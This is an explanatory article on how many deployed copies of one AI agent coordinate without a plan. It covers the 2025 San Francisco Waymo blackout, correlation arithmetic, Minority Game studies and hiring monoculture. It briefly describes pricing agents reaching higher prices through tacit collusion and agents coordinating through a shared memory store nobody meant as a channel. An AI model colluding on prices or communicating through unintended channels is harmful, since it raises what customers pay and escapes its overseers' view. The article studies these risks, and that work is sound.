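# Unplanned coordination among many deployed copies of one AI agent

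## What it means for copies of one agent to coordinate without a plan

Many copies of an AI agent coordinate without a plan when they work for different users and their separate choices add up to an effect that nobody intended. An agent is a program that can take actions, such as booking, buying, setting prices and sending requests, as well as answer questions. Since all the copies follow the same rule, they often do the same thing at the same moment. This is usually harmless, but it becomes harmful when the copies compete for something scarce or influence the same price. Research draws on the economics of collusion and market crashes and on newer experiments with language models, but one well-documented case involves cars.

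### The San Francisco robotaxis

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service in the city, and its driving software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first sends a request to Waymo's Remote Assistance staff to confirm that it may cross, and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the blacked-out area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. For the first few hours they had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the confirmation requests began to "markedly exceed typical request volume", answers slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 p.m.

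By Waymo's own account, the cars' identical requests overloaded the people who answered them. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, described a "concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company named the volume of requests as the main reason for the stoppage, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The staffing figures make this credible. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of Remote Assistance agents on duty at about 70 worldwide, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Seventy people can serve 3,000 cars as long as each car rarely sends a request and the requests come at unrelated times, but a blackout causes hundreds of cars to send them in the same hour.

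It is less clear how much of the trouble the requests caused. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, and the cars resumed driving on their own after over 96% of them. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, but the company did not break down the total by cause. It also did not disclose how many requests came in or how long the answers took. A spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once, though some news coverage misreported the 1,593 stops as 1,500 cars. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the company blames the city-wide gridlock mainly on the outage.

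The city's records give the other side. In the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the agency (SFMTA) counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the Saturday before. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold, and a stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency concedes that it cannot easily separate the cars' effect from the outage's. One of its entries also fits the overload story badly: firefighters found a Waymo car blocking traffic at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests. The overload probably explains much of the evening, then, but not every stopped car. (Waymo paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 for a different reason: its cars could not get through flooded streets, as reported by Campbell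 (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.)

### Policies, copies and deployments

A policy is the rule, learned or written, that turns what an agent observes into what it does. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, write it as a function from inputs to a probability distribution over actions. It has to be a distribution because the same input can lead to different actions. With some language models, researchers can calculate the distribution directly. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, wrote an agent's recent history into a prompt, took the scores the model assigned to the permitted next words, and converted them into probabilities.

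A copy is one of several running instances of an agent that all share the same policy. A deployment is a copy, or a group of copies, working for one user or firm with its own instructions, data and tools. Instructions count here as part of a copy's input, not its policy, so two copies with different system prompts (the standing instructions that a deployer writes) still share a policy but receive different inputs.

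Copies can therefore give different answers because their instructions or data differ, or because of sampling, in which a language model picks its words by weighted random draw. Even with sampling, copies often agree. If a policy gives one answer nine times in ten and another answer the rest of the time, two copies that draw separately will agree in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Real policies are often about that lopsided. When Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 language models for any city, any colour, any flower and so on, with no reward for matching, two copies of one model gave the same answer 58% of the time on average, and two people did so 14% of the time. Instructing each copy to answer as a particular person, with a given age, job and education, moved the answers closer to the human pattern but left a clear gap.

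Agents can behave alike without being copies, and it matters for an assessment whether they share weights (the numbers that training fixes), a vendor, or only broadly similar training. Sharing weights has the strongest effect. The 58% in the experiment above drops to 36% on average over all pairs of models. Sharing a vendor has surprisingly little effect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 349 models on one leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong answers would give about 13%. Coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture added about 8. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the agreement was 60% against 33% by chance, and a common company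 added only 2 points.

More accurate models also had more of their mistakes in common, even across companies and architectures. One pair, from Google and the firm Writer, chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Agents on different weights are not strictly copies, and when many decision-makers rely on models that behave alike, it is called monoculture. But someone who screens for unplanned coordination by counting vendors will overestimate the number of independent decision-makers.

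### What counts and what does not

Unplanned coordination has three conditions. First, the copies' choices are linked, so knowing what one copy did helps predict what another will do. Second, the choices meet in a shared environment, such as a market, a road network or a queue, where one copy's action changes what the others get. Third, no user, developer or agent aimed at the combined effect. If ten thousand copies recommend the same novel to ten thousand readers, their choices are linked and nobody planned it, but the choices hardly affect one another unless the readers all go to one library. All three conditions held in San Francisco, where the blackout linked the cars' requests, the requests met in the Remote Assistance queue, and nobody wanted the queue to fill up.

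Coordination is planned when a single orchestrator, a program that splits a job into parts and hands them out, runs all the agents. If one user's orchestrator sends forty copies to the same website and the site goes down, the copies were following a plan, though a bad one, and they make up a single deployment. The coordination is unplanned if forty users each run a few copies that together bring the site down. Waymo's fleet is a borderline case because one company operates all the cars. It counts as unplanned because each car carried its own rider and its own software determined when to ask for help, with no central dispatcher timing the requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suspected that this independence was part of the difficulty, since clearing such a jam may mean freeing certain cars before others, which is hard for a system that treats each car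 as independent. Waymo could still change every car's software at once, whereas copies that work for competing firms may have no operator who can do that.

Agents that message each other and agree on a higher price also fall outside the definition, because they aimed at that price even if no human did. Agents that exchange no messages may meet it. Their prices can stay high just because each seller expects the others to react to what it charges, which is called tacit collusion.

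The case is harder when agents communicate through a channel that nobody intended for that purpose. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment with four agents, two of which held complementary halves of a computation. The agents could write to a common store, but the experimenters neither told them that others could read it nor asked them to collaborate. In two separately built versions, the two agents succeeded jointly in 49 and 47 of 50 runs. With private stores they never did. When the experimenters removed an instruction to check the workspace again before submitting, one model fell from 50 successes in 50 runs to one. Although no person planned this coordination, the agents read and used each other's notes, so it belongs with messaging. The private-store condition is also a useful test in practice. If an effect disappears once the copies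 lose their common files, it came from communication, and the remedy is to close the channel.

A fault in one copy is an ordinary malfunction. If a corrupted file makes a single shopping agent order 900 lamps, its choice has no connection to what other copies choose, and stopping that agent fixes the problem. (The car at the substation may have been a case of this kind, but the records are inconclusive.) But a fault in the shared policy is present in every copy, and the same input can trigger it in all of them.

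Copies can meet this definition even when each one behaves correctly, and ordinary testing is most likely to miss this case. Each robotaxi that stopped and requested confirmation was doing what its designers intended. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and spoke of an "operational management failure". Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its present scale. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights do not need to request confirmation.

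*Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports a cleaner laboratory measurement of the same effect. Groups of four agents, each a separate call to the same model, performed a task that went best when a third of the agents took part. They could not communicate. When all four prompts contained the same random ID number, GPT-6 Sol agents took part at roughly the same average rate as with private numbers, so that rate alone would not have revealed a problem. But 91% of the groups acted unanimously, compared with the 19% expected from independent choices, and the group's loss was almost four times what independent choices would have produced.

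### Three routes

Copies can respond alike to a common input, such as a news item, an ID number or a row of dark traffic lights, without any contact between them. One copy's action can also move a price or lengthen a queue, and the other copies then respond to the change. Copies that can see one another's choices can conform, and Flint and colleagues found that this conformity is sometimes so strong that a whole population settles on the option a single copy would have been less likely to pick.

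One incident can involve more than one route. The dark signals were a common input, but the stopped cars then became obstacles too. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others.

### Games that reward matching and games that reward differing

Whether similar choices do harm depends on the situation. In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A description of a game lists the players, the choices open to each, and the payoff for every combination of choices. In the two games below, two copies each pick road A or road B, separately and at the same time, and both receive the payoff shown.

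| Copy 1 takes | Copy 2 takes | Payoff if the game rewards matching | Payoff if the game rewards differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 1 | 0 |
| A | B | 0 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The matching game has two equilibria, one where both copies choose A and one where both choose B, because a copy that switches alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. Two friends trying to find each other without a phone face a similar game. In the differing game, the equilibria are the two combinations in which the copies take different roads. Scarce things, such as road space or the attention of seventy human assistants, tend to produce differing games, though real ones have many players and payoffs that fall gradually.

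Ballestero and colleagues show why being a copy helps in matching games and hurts in differing ones. To reach an equilibrium of the differing game, one copy has to take A and the other B, but two copies with the same input have no way to decide which of them should take A. If their policy is also deterministic, so that a given input always leads to the same action, they choose the same action every time and get 0, the lowest possible payoff.

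Choosing at random helps, and it needs no plan. A copy that picks between two roads by flipping a fair coin gets 1/2 on average, whatever the other copy does. With n roads, picking at random guarantees an average of (n − 1)/n, which is 4/5 for five roads. Two copies that both pick at random are also in a Nash equilibrium, since neither can do better by favouring a road. The language models in the experiment fell well short of random choice. Even when the instructions promised a reward only for different answers, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people.

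## Working out whether alike choices would do harm, and how much

The first step is screening, which mostly takes arithmetic rather than experiments. An assessor lists everything the copies jointly affect, such as a price, a queue or a pool of applicants, and notes how much of each the copies account for and whether alike choices help or hurt there. A shopping agent can put several items on the list, because its copies affect the load on a shop's website, the stock of a scarce toy and the toy's price.

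| What the copies jointly affect | Share to write down | What matching does |
|---|---|---|
| A queue, a road or a server | Their part of all requests at the busiest time | Hurts, because everyone waits or the service fails |
| The price of something they trade | Their part of the trading volume | Hurts, because they all buy or sell at once |
| The prices they set for sellers | Their part of the market's sales | May help the sellers and hurt the customers |
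| A pool of job or loan applicants | Their part of the openings | Hurts if they all overlook the same good applicants |
| A file format or a meeting place | Their part of the users | Helps |

The copies' share depends on where the assessor measures it. Waymo's cars are a small part of San Francisco's traffic, but they made up the entire queue for Remote Assistance. The assessment also depends on whose losses are counted. Copies that set prices for competing sellers may earn more for their users by matching prices while customers pay more, and an assessor who checks only for losses to the copies' own users will miss that harm.

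*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) suggests asking, for agents that control infrastructure, whether they compete for a limited resource, whether an overload would be dangerous, and whether a simple random rule would do the job instead. The assessor can also quickly check the worst case. If the resource could handle every copy acting in the same minute, the assessor can usually rule it out as a concern.

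### Identical agents cannot reason their way apart

A capable agent can foresee that its copies will crowd together and still fail to avoid it. Suppose four copies each have a job to run, and there are four idle servers that each work well with one job. Any fixed rule sends all four jobs to the same server. If the rule is to take the first server on the list, they all go to server 1. A copy that foresees this and switches to server 2 will meet the other three there, because they foresaw it too, and another round of foresight only moves the collision to server 3. This happens because the reasoning is part of the policy, however long it runs, so copies with the same policy and the same input choose the same server.

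Random choice spreads the copies better, but still not well. If each of the four copies picks one of the four servers at random, there are 4⁴ = 256 equally likely combinations. All four copies pick different servers in 4! = 24 of these (9.4%) and the same server in only 4 (1.6%). On average, 2.7 servers are in use, and any given copy has a server to itself 42% of the time.

Larger groups do slightly worse. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) reviews the Kolkata restaurant problem, in which N agents each choose one of N restaurants. Each restaurant can serve only one customer, and agents who choose the same restaurant all go hungry. When N is large and the agents choose at random, about 37% of them eat. When they learn from earlier rounds, 50% to 80% eat.

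The copies can do better than random choice only if something differs between them, such as a serial number. If copy 1 takes server 1, copy 2 takes server 2 and so on, nobody collides. But someone has to hand out the numbers, and across competing firms there is usually nobody to do it. A random draw needs no such authority, provided that each copy makes its own. Mori and Johnson point out that every agent can safely follow the same random policy if the draws are independent. The danger comes from similar deterministic reasoning about the same history.

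### From correlation to an effective number of deciders

Real copies fall somewhere between perfect collision and independence, and a short calculation turns their correlation into a size of swing. Write each copy's choice as a number, for example 1 if it sends a request and 0 if it does not. Let s² be the variance of one copy's choice (the average squared distance from its mean) and let r be the correlation between any two copies. The variance of the sum of N choices has N terms of s², one for each copy, and N(N − 1) terms of r·s², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average choice:

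s² [(1 − r)/N + r]

The part (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero as N grows, but r stays where it is. For independent copies the variance would be s²/N. Setting the two equal shows how many independent agents would vary as much as the actual copies do, which is the effective number of deciders:

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

For 1,000 copies at r = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.3 = 300.7, so there are about 3.3 effective deciders. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 17 times (√300.7) that of 1,000 independent agents. Adding more copies hardly changes the number of effective deciders, because it can never exceed 1/r. Ten thousand copies at the same correlation still amount to about 3.3 effective deciders.

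| Correlation r | Effective deciders among 1,000 copies | Spread compared with independent copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 3.3 times |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 17 times |
| 1 | 1 | 32 times |

Someone comparing two copies side by side would not notice a correlation of 0.01 between their choices, but with that correlation a thousand copies are statistically equivalent to only about a hundred independent ones.

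Suppose each of the 1,000 copies sends a request in one minute out of ten, so that 100 requests arrive in an average minute. If the copies are independent, the standard deviation is 9.5 requests, and a service built for 150 requests a minute will practically never overload. If the correlation between copies is r = 0.3, the standard deviation is about 165. Because the number of requests cannot fall below zero, a spread that wide cannot come from a bell curve around 100. One way to produce it is a shared signal that comes on in one minute out of ten. Each copy follows the signal 55% of the time and otherwise chooses independently, with the same one-in-ten chance of sending a request. About 45 requests then arrive in nine minutes out of ten, and about 590 in the tenth. Someone who watched the service for five quiet minutes would conclude that it had spare capacity.

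When many copies make up a fraction w of all users, swings in their demand move total demand per user by roughly w·s·√r. In the example, if all users send requests at the same rate, copies that make up 5% of users move total demand by about 8% of its average, and copies that make up half of users move it by about 82%. The assessor can compare that figure with the spare capacity. At this stage r is a guess, so several values are worth trying.

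Correlation also makes it less useful to pool many agents' votes or trades, because their errors don't average out as well. A majority of 1,000 independent agents, each right 60% of the time, is almost always right. At r = 0.3, the majority is right only about 65% of the time, according to an approximation in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). The approximation is rough because it fits a normal curve to the equivalent of three voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine different language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The formula gives 2.2 effective votes for that panel, and it closely matched the measured values for panels of every size. Five judges provided 90% as many effective votes as all nine. On two of the three test sets, the best single judge beat the panel, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

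The formulas assume that all the choices have the same variance. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, r is their average. The formulas also describe only how far the total strays from its mean, and the mean itself can be harmful. Mori and Johnson ran groups of three agents that competed for a resource with room for one. When they prompted all three to be optimistic, the resource overloaded in 89% of rounds, but the correlations were so low that their index of effective diversity was 2.98 out of a possible 3. Each agent made a request about nine times in ten, and correlation measures only whether the agents depart from their average rates together. An assessor therefore needs the average rate of each choice as well as r. Mori and Johnson's index also squares the correlations, so its values are not comparable with the effective number above. For 1,000 copies at r = 0.3, the index would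 be 11.

### El Farol and the Minority Game

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied whether agents that play repeatedly can use what they learn from past crowds to spread out. Arthur (1994), in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, imagined 100 people who decide each week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. An evening there is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come. The people cannot talk to one another and know only how many came in past weeks. Any forecast that they all share turns out to be wrong. For example, if they all expect a quiet night, they all go and the bar is crowded.

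In Arthur's simulations, each agent had its own random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance settled at 60, although no agent aimed for that and individual agents kept switching rules. This result depends on the variety of rules. Arthur notes that it fails if every rule predicts fewer than 60, because then all 100 agents always go, and he leaves readers to consider what would happen if all the agents had the same set of rules. In his set-up, accuracy depends only on the public attendance figures, so the same rule would be best for everyone, and each week the bar would be either full or empty. Copies of an AI agent with a common history and no randomness of their own would be in the same position.

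The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem into the Minority Game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of agents each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each agent sees which side won in each of the last m rounds and has a few strategies, each a table listing a choice for every possible history. The agent uses whichever strategy would have scored best so far. *Shedding light on El Farol* showed that the known results for the Minority Game carry over to Arthur's bar.

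The usual measure of crowding is the variance of the difference in size between the two sides, divided by N. It equals 1 if every agent tosses a coin, and when both sides are equally popular on average, it is the familiar factor 1 + (N − 1)r. It can fall below 1, which means that the agents avoid one another and the correlation r is negative. Its value depends mostly on α, the number of possible histories (2 to the power m) divided by N.

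Moro's *The Minority Game* presents simulations of 301 agents with memories of 2, 7 and 15 rounds. When α is very large, as with a memory of 15, the agents do about as well as if they chose at random. They do better at intermediate values. Challet and Marsili's *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game* puts the smallest swings at an α of about 0.34, while Moro puts them nearer 0.5. When α is small, many agents share so little information that they act in crowds, and the swings grow in proportion to N instead of its square root. So learning can spread agents out without any plan, but these agents have the advantage of starting with different, randomly drawn strategies, which copies of one policy lack.

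Language models have not done well in such games so far. Mori and Johnson ran groups of four agents competing for two places. Larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, whereas agents that each tossed a coin would do so in 31%. The groups were small, the models were older, and the runs differed in the agents' prompted personalities and in how much randomness they had. The comparison with coin-tossing is more convincing than the claim that larger models do worse.

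### How many users of a better model are too many

A strong model can outguess everyone else until too many others deploy it as well. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) calculate that point for a Minority Game with two groups. Most of the agents run a weaker model and lean slightly towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + e. The rest, a share f of the total, run a stronger model that detects the lean and takes the opposite side with probability q.

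Per agent, the weaker group adds 2e(1 − f) to the crowd on the side it favours, and the stronger group pulls (2q − 1)f the other way. The pulls balance at the share

f* = 2e / (2e + 2q − 1)

With e = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. The side the stronger model picks is the emptier one until more than a quarter of the agents use that model, after which their own choices make that side the more crowded one. The threshold is lower for a more reliable model, and would fall to about 0.17 if q were 1.

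Past f*, the outcome depends on how the stronger agents treat one another, and Chong and colleagues calculate two extremes. In the herding case, they all keep following the same rule, and in a large population their lead immediately becomes an equally large deficit. With a win scored as +1 and a defeat as −1, the numbers above mean they go from 0.8 points per round ahead of the weaker agents to 0.8 behind. In the sharing case, they divide themselves between the sides as well as the game allows and keep a lead of 2e/f, which would be 0.4 points if half the population used the stronger model. This lead no longer depends on q, so a more capable model would not increase it.

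The threshold assumes a large population, draws that are independent given the history, a fixed lean for each history, and values of e and q that stay the same as the stronger model spreads, so it describes play before anyone adapts. The threshold is higher in small groups, at 0.30 for 11 agents with the same e and q.

Chong and colleagues also ran a pilot with 11 agents, some on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The agents saw the last three winning sides and their own results, but not which models the others used. The researchers ran each set-up one to three times. Each run had 100 rounds, and the first 50 did not count.

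| Agents on the stronger model, out of 11 | Measured lead per round | Herding predicts | Sharing predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 |

The results are much closer to herding. The choices of the six agents running the stronger model had a correlation of 0.25, making the six equivalent to 2.7 independent agents, while the weaker agents' choices were almost uncorrelated. When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, each lost an average of 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 when all ran the weaker one. Giving every agent a private random number did not restore the stronger model's lead.

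But the pilot is too small to determine the threshold. The lead disappeared at a share of about 0.13, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.16. The predicted value was 0.14, but its 95% range runs from 0.07 to 0.25, so almost any threshold at a low share would have agreed with it. The lone agent's lead of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.13, so it may be due to chance. The loss at six agents comes from only two runs, with results of −0.25 and −0.41, and no run tested a share between 0.27 and 0.55.

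The stronger model may also not have been predicting the crowd's choices at all. A group of six that followed any shared rule, even one unrelated to the crowd, would lose about 0.28 points, because six out of 11 is a majority whichever option the group picks. This is arguably the more useful finding for screening, since it means that once copies form a majority, a shared habit is enough to hurt them, whether or not it reflects any skill.

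### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone's decisions worse

Copies can also do harm where there is no queue to overload. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

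If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires later gets the runner-up on a list whose mistakes it shares with its rival. If it ranked the candidates independently, it would often get its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill. After hiring its favourite, the committee can take the next name on the same list, or it can meet again the next day, rank the remaining candidates afresh and hire the new favourite. Meeting again is better in many models of ranking errors.

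They prove that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that each firm does best to adopt, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would be better off if neither adopted it. The first condition is that when two independent rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's first choice is still better, on average, than its second. The second is that a firm gains when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better candidates available. The loss requires no shock or malfunction, so it can persist unnoticed.

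The loss may be small. In one example with three candidates, the hires are worth about 4% less than if both firms had used human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kleinberg and Raghavan can also construct cases where the people hired cost more than they produce, but nothing suggests these are typical.

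An example by Ballestero and colleagues isolates the harm done by alike choices, because all the methods in it are equally accurate. Half of the job seekers in a large market are productive, and two firms each have openings for a quarter of all the job seekers. Each firm's AI agent can read either the CVs or the recommendation letters, which are equally informative but have unrelated errors. Of the people each firm hires, 73% are productive if the agents read different documents, but only 69% are if both agents read the same one.

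The difference comes from how much the firms' job offers overlap. When both agents read CVs, the same half of the applicants get offers from both firms, and each firm loses half of its candidates to the other. When the agents read different documents, the offers overlap less, so each firm can fill its posts with offers to about 31% of the applicants and can be more selective. The four-point gap depends on the simplifications, above all the assumptions that the errors in CVs and letters are unrelated and that each agent reads only one of the two documents. If applicants wrote both with the same AI tool, reading different ones would presumably help less.

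### When alike choices are harmless or useful

Some of these results reverse when an assumption changes. If a shared algorithm is much more accurate than the alternatives, its accuracy outweighs the lost independence and everyone gains by using it. In Plackett-Luce, a standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference when the alternatives are equally accurate. In another case, with 15 candidates and errors that are occasionally very large, the firm that hires later does better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate one of its own. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that anyone who can simulate the candidates and the errors can check the two conditions directly. Adding this check to the screen for a hiring or lending system takes little extra work.

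Copies of an agent have an advantage when the goal is to make the same choice. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded pairs for naming the same city, colour and so on, two copies of one model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for two people. Copies that need to agree on a file format, a unit of measurement or a place to hand over a parcel will probably do so without exchanging a message.

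One policy can contain some choices that help when every copy makes them and others that can do harm, so the assessor has to screen each choice separately. It helped that every robotaxi in San Francisco treated a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, because a crossing works best when all drivers follow one rule. The same software also had the cars request confirmation at dark signals, but those requests should be listed separately because they went into a queue that about 70 people had to answer.

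## Measuring how often copies make the same choice

Screening relies on a guessed correlation between copies. A tester can replace the guess with a measurement by asking many copies the same question separately and counting how often two of them give the same answer.

### Running the test

The tester writes a prompt as close as possible to what a deployed copy would receive and sends it many times, each in a new conversation. Answers that differ only in spelling or phrasing count as the same. The agreement rate is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. If 40 of 50 copies name Paris and 10 name Tokyo, the rate is (40 × 39 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49), or 67%.

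A high rate does not yet mean that the choices are linked. Copies that ask for help 5% of the time, whatever the situation, will agree in 90.5% of cases (0.05² + 0.95²) with no link between them. So the tester repeats the question in many situations and works out two figures. A is the agreement rate between copies in the same situation, averaged over all situations. B is the rate that independent choices with the same overall averages would give. If there are two options and the copies choose one of them with overall probability p, then B = p² + (1 − p)². For copies of one policy, the pairwise correlation is

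r = (A − B) / (1 − B)

and this r goes into the formula for the effective number of deciders.

Overall averages can hide almost complete agreement between copies. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had models play a two-option game in which the safest policy is to choose each option half the time. In the symmetric version, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each chose the two options about equally often overall. But Foster had reversed the order of the options in half of the prompts, and in one of the game's two roles each model chose the first-listed option in at least 348 of 360 replies. Two copies given the same prompt in that role would therefore agree at least 93% of the time, compared with 50% for independent choices, so r is at least 0.87. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) similarly distinguishes the variety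 of written answers to one prompt from the variety across all prompts.

The rate at which copies of one model agree is a poor guide to the rate for another model. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), five separate samples of Claude Sonnet 4.5 all chose the same action in 92.7% of game scenarios, while five samples of GPT-5 did so in 61.4%.

The test can also link the copies' choices in ways that deployment would not. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable pattern across one model's errors when its answers were drawn independently. A pattern appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed (the number that starts a random generator) or worked examples. Each call therefore needs its own seed, and the copies should share only what deployed copies would share.

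A small sample is enough to detect strong agreement, but it can easily miss a weak correlation. A correlation of 0.01, which already matters in a group of a thousand copies, raises the agreement rate on an evenly split choice only from 50% to 50.5%. Detecting that difference by comparing separate pairs of copies would take about 40,000 pairs. Counting how many copies choose a given option in each situation requires fewer answers. If 100 copies answer in each of 100 situations, a correlation of 0.01 nearly doubles the variance of these totals (1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99), an increase that would almost never occur by chance.

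Finally, the tester repeats the test twice, first with a reward for matching another copy and then with a reward for differing from it. Copies that agree by habit may be able to stop when they are rewarded for differing.

### Sixteen models and 301 people

Ballestero and colleagues ran all three versions with their 12 questions on topics such as cities, colours and numbers. There was a picking arm, in which any valid answer would do, a matching arm and a differing arm. They put each question to each of 16 models 50 times per arm, for a total of 28,800 answers. They also recruited 301 people online, assigned each to one arm, and offered them a one-dollar bonus on top of a one-dollar fee. The models were given only the instructions, with no reward.

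| Two copies, or two people, give the same answer | Any answer will do | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Average of 16 models | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

In every experimental condition, each of the 16 models agreed with its copies more often than people agreed with one another. Most models adjusted in the right direction when the reward changed, but Gemma 3 27B hardly adjusted.

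Ballestero and colleagues divide this likeness into two parts. Primary monoculture is the baseline likeness when nothing depends on it, here 58%. Strategic monoculture is the adjustment agents make when they are rewarded for matching or differing, here a rise of 14 points for matching and a fall of 31 points for differing. The adjustment is visible in the numbers the models chose. When any number would do, 70% of their answers were 7 or 42, and only 5.8% were 1. When matching was rewarded, 78.8% were 1.

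The picking arm is the closest to real conditions for most deployments, because a copy that books a table or reads a CV usually has no indication that its choice will interact with other copies' choices. Pairs of models that agreed more in this arm also tended to agree more in the other two, so it is a fair guide to them.

The size of the strategic part depends on how the prompts are worded. The matching and differing prompts told the models to think thoroughly, but the picking prompt did not. When Ballestero and colleagues added that instruction to the picking prompt, agreement for the 14 models still available fell from 57% to 45%. Agreement for the same models was 26% when they were rewarded for differing. So about 12 of the 31 percentage points that look like a response to the reward may come from thinking longer, and a tester should use the same instruction in all three prompts.

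### Correct reasoning, same answer

Most models understood what the differing task required. Ballestero and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning. The share of texts in which the model looked for an obscure answer was 68 points higher in the differing arm than in the picking arm, but agreement was only 31 points lower. Copies that look for an obscure answer in the same way will often choose the same one.

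The models could think of many alternatives. When the researchers asked them for lists of up to 100 valid answers, most of the lists were nearly full. When each copy then picked at random from its own list, two copies of one model agreed 12% of the time, less than half the rate in the differing arm. Sampling more randomly, assigning personas and pairing different models also lowered agreement, but people still did better.

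Foster found the same gap between reasoning and choice in newer models, in versions of the game with unequal prizes. Foster read 20 replies by Claude Haiku 5.5 in one of the roles. In all 20, the model worked out the correct proportions for mixing the two options, then argued for choosing just one. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in theory it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

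Telling the models whom they are playing hardly helps. In their main experiment, Ballestero and colleagues told each model that the other player was another language model. When they instead said it was an identical copy, agreement rose by 1.7 points where matching was rewarded and fell by 2.0 points where differing was rewarded. In the second case, the models reasoned at greater length and mentioned randomising more often, but their choices barely changed.

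### Thirteen models that know they face copies

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, 2026) tested whether copies can do better than an equilibrium without communicating. They told every model that the other players were running the same model, and had it play each game once. A score of 0 means the players together earned what they would in a Nash equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy (the worst such equilibrium, if there are several). The best possible joint result scores +1 and the worst scores −1.

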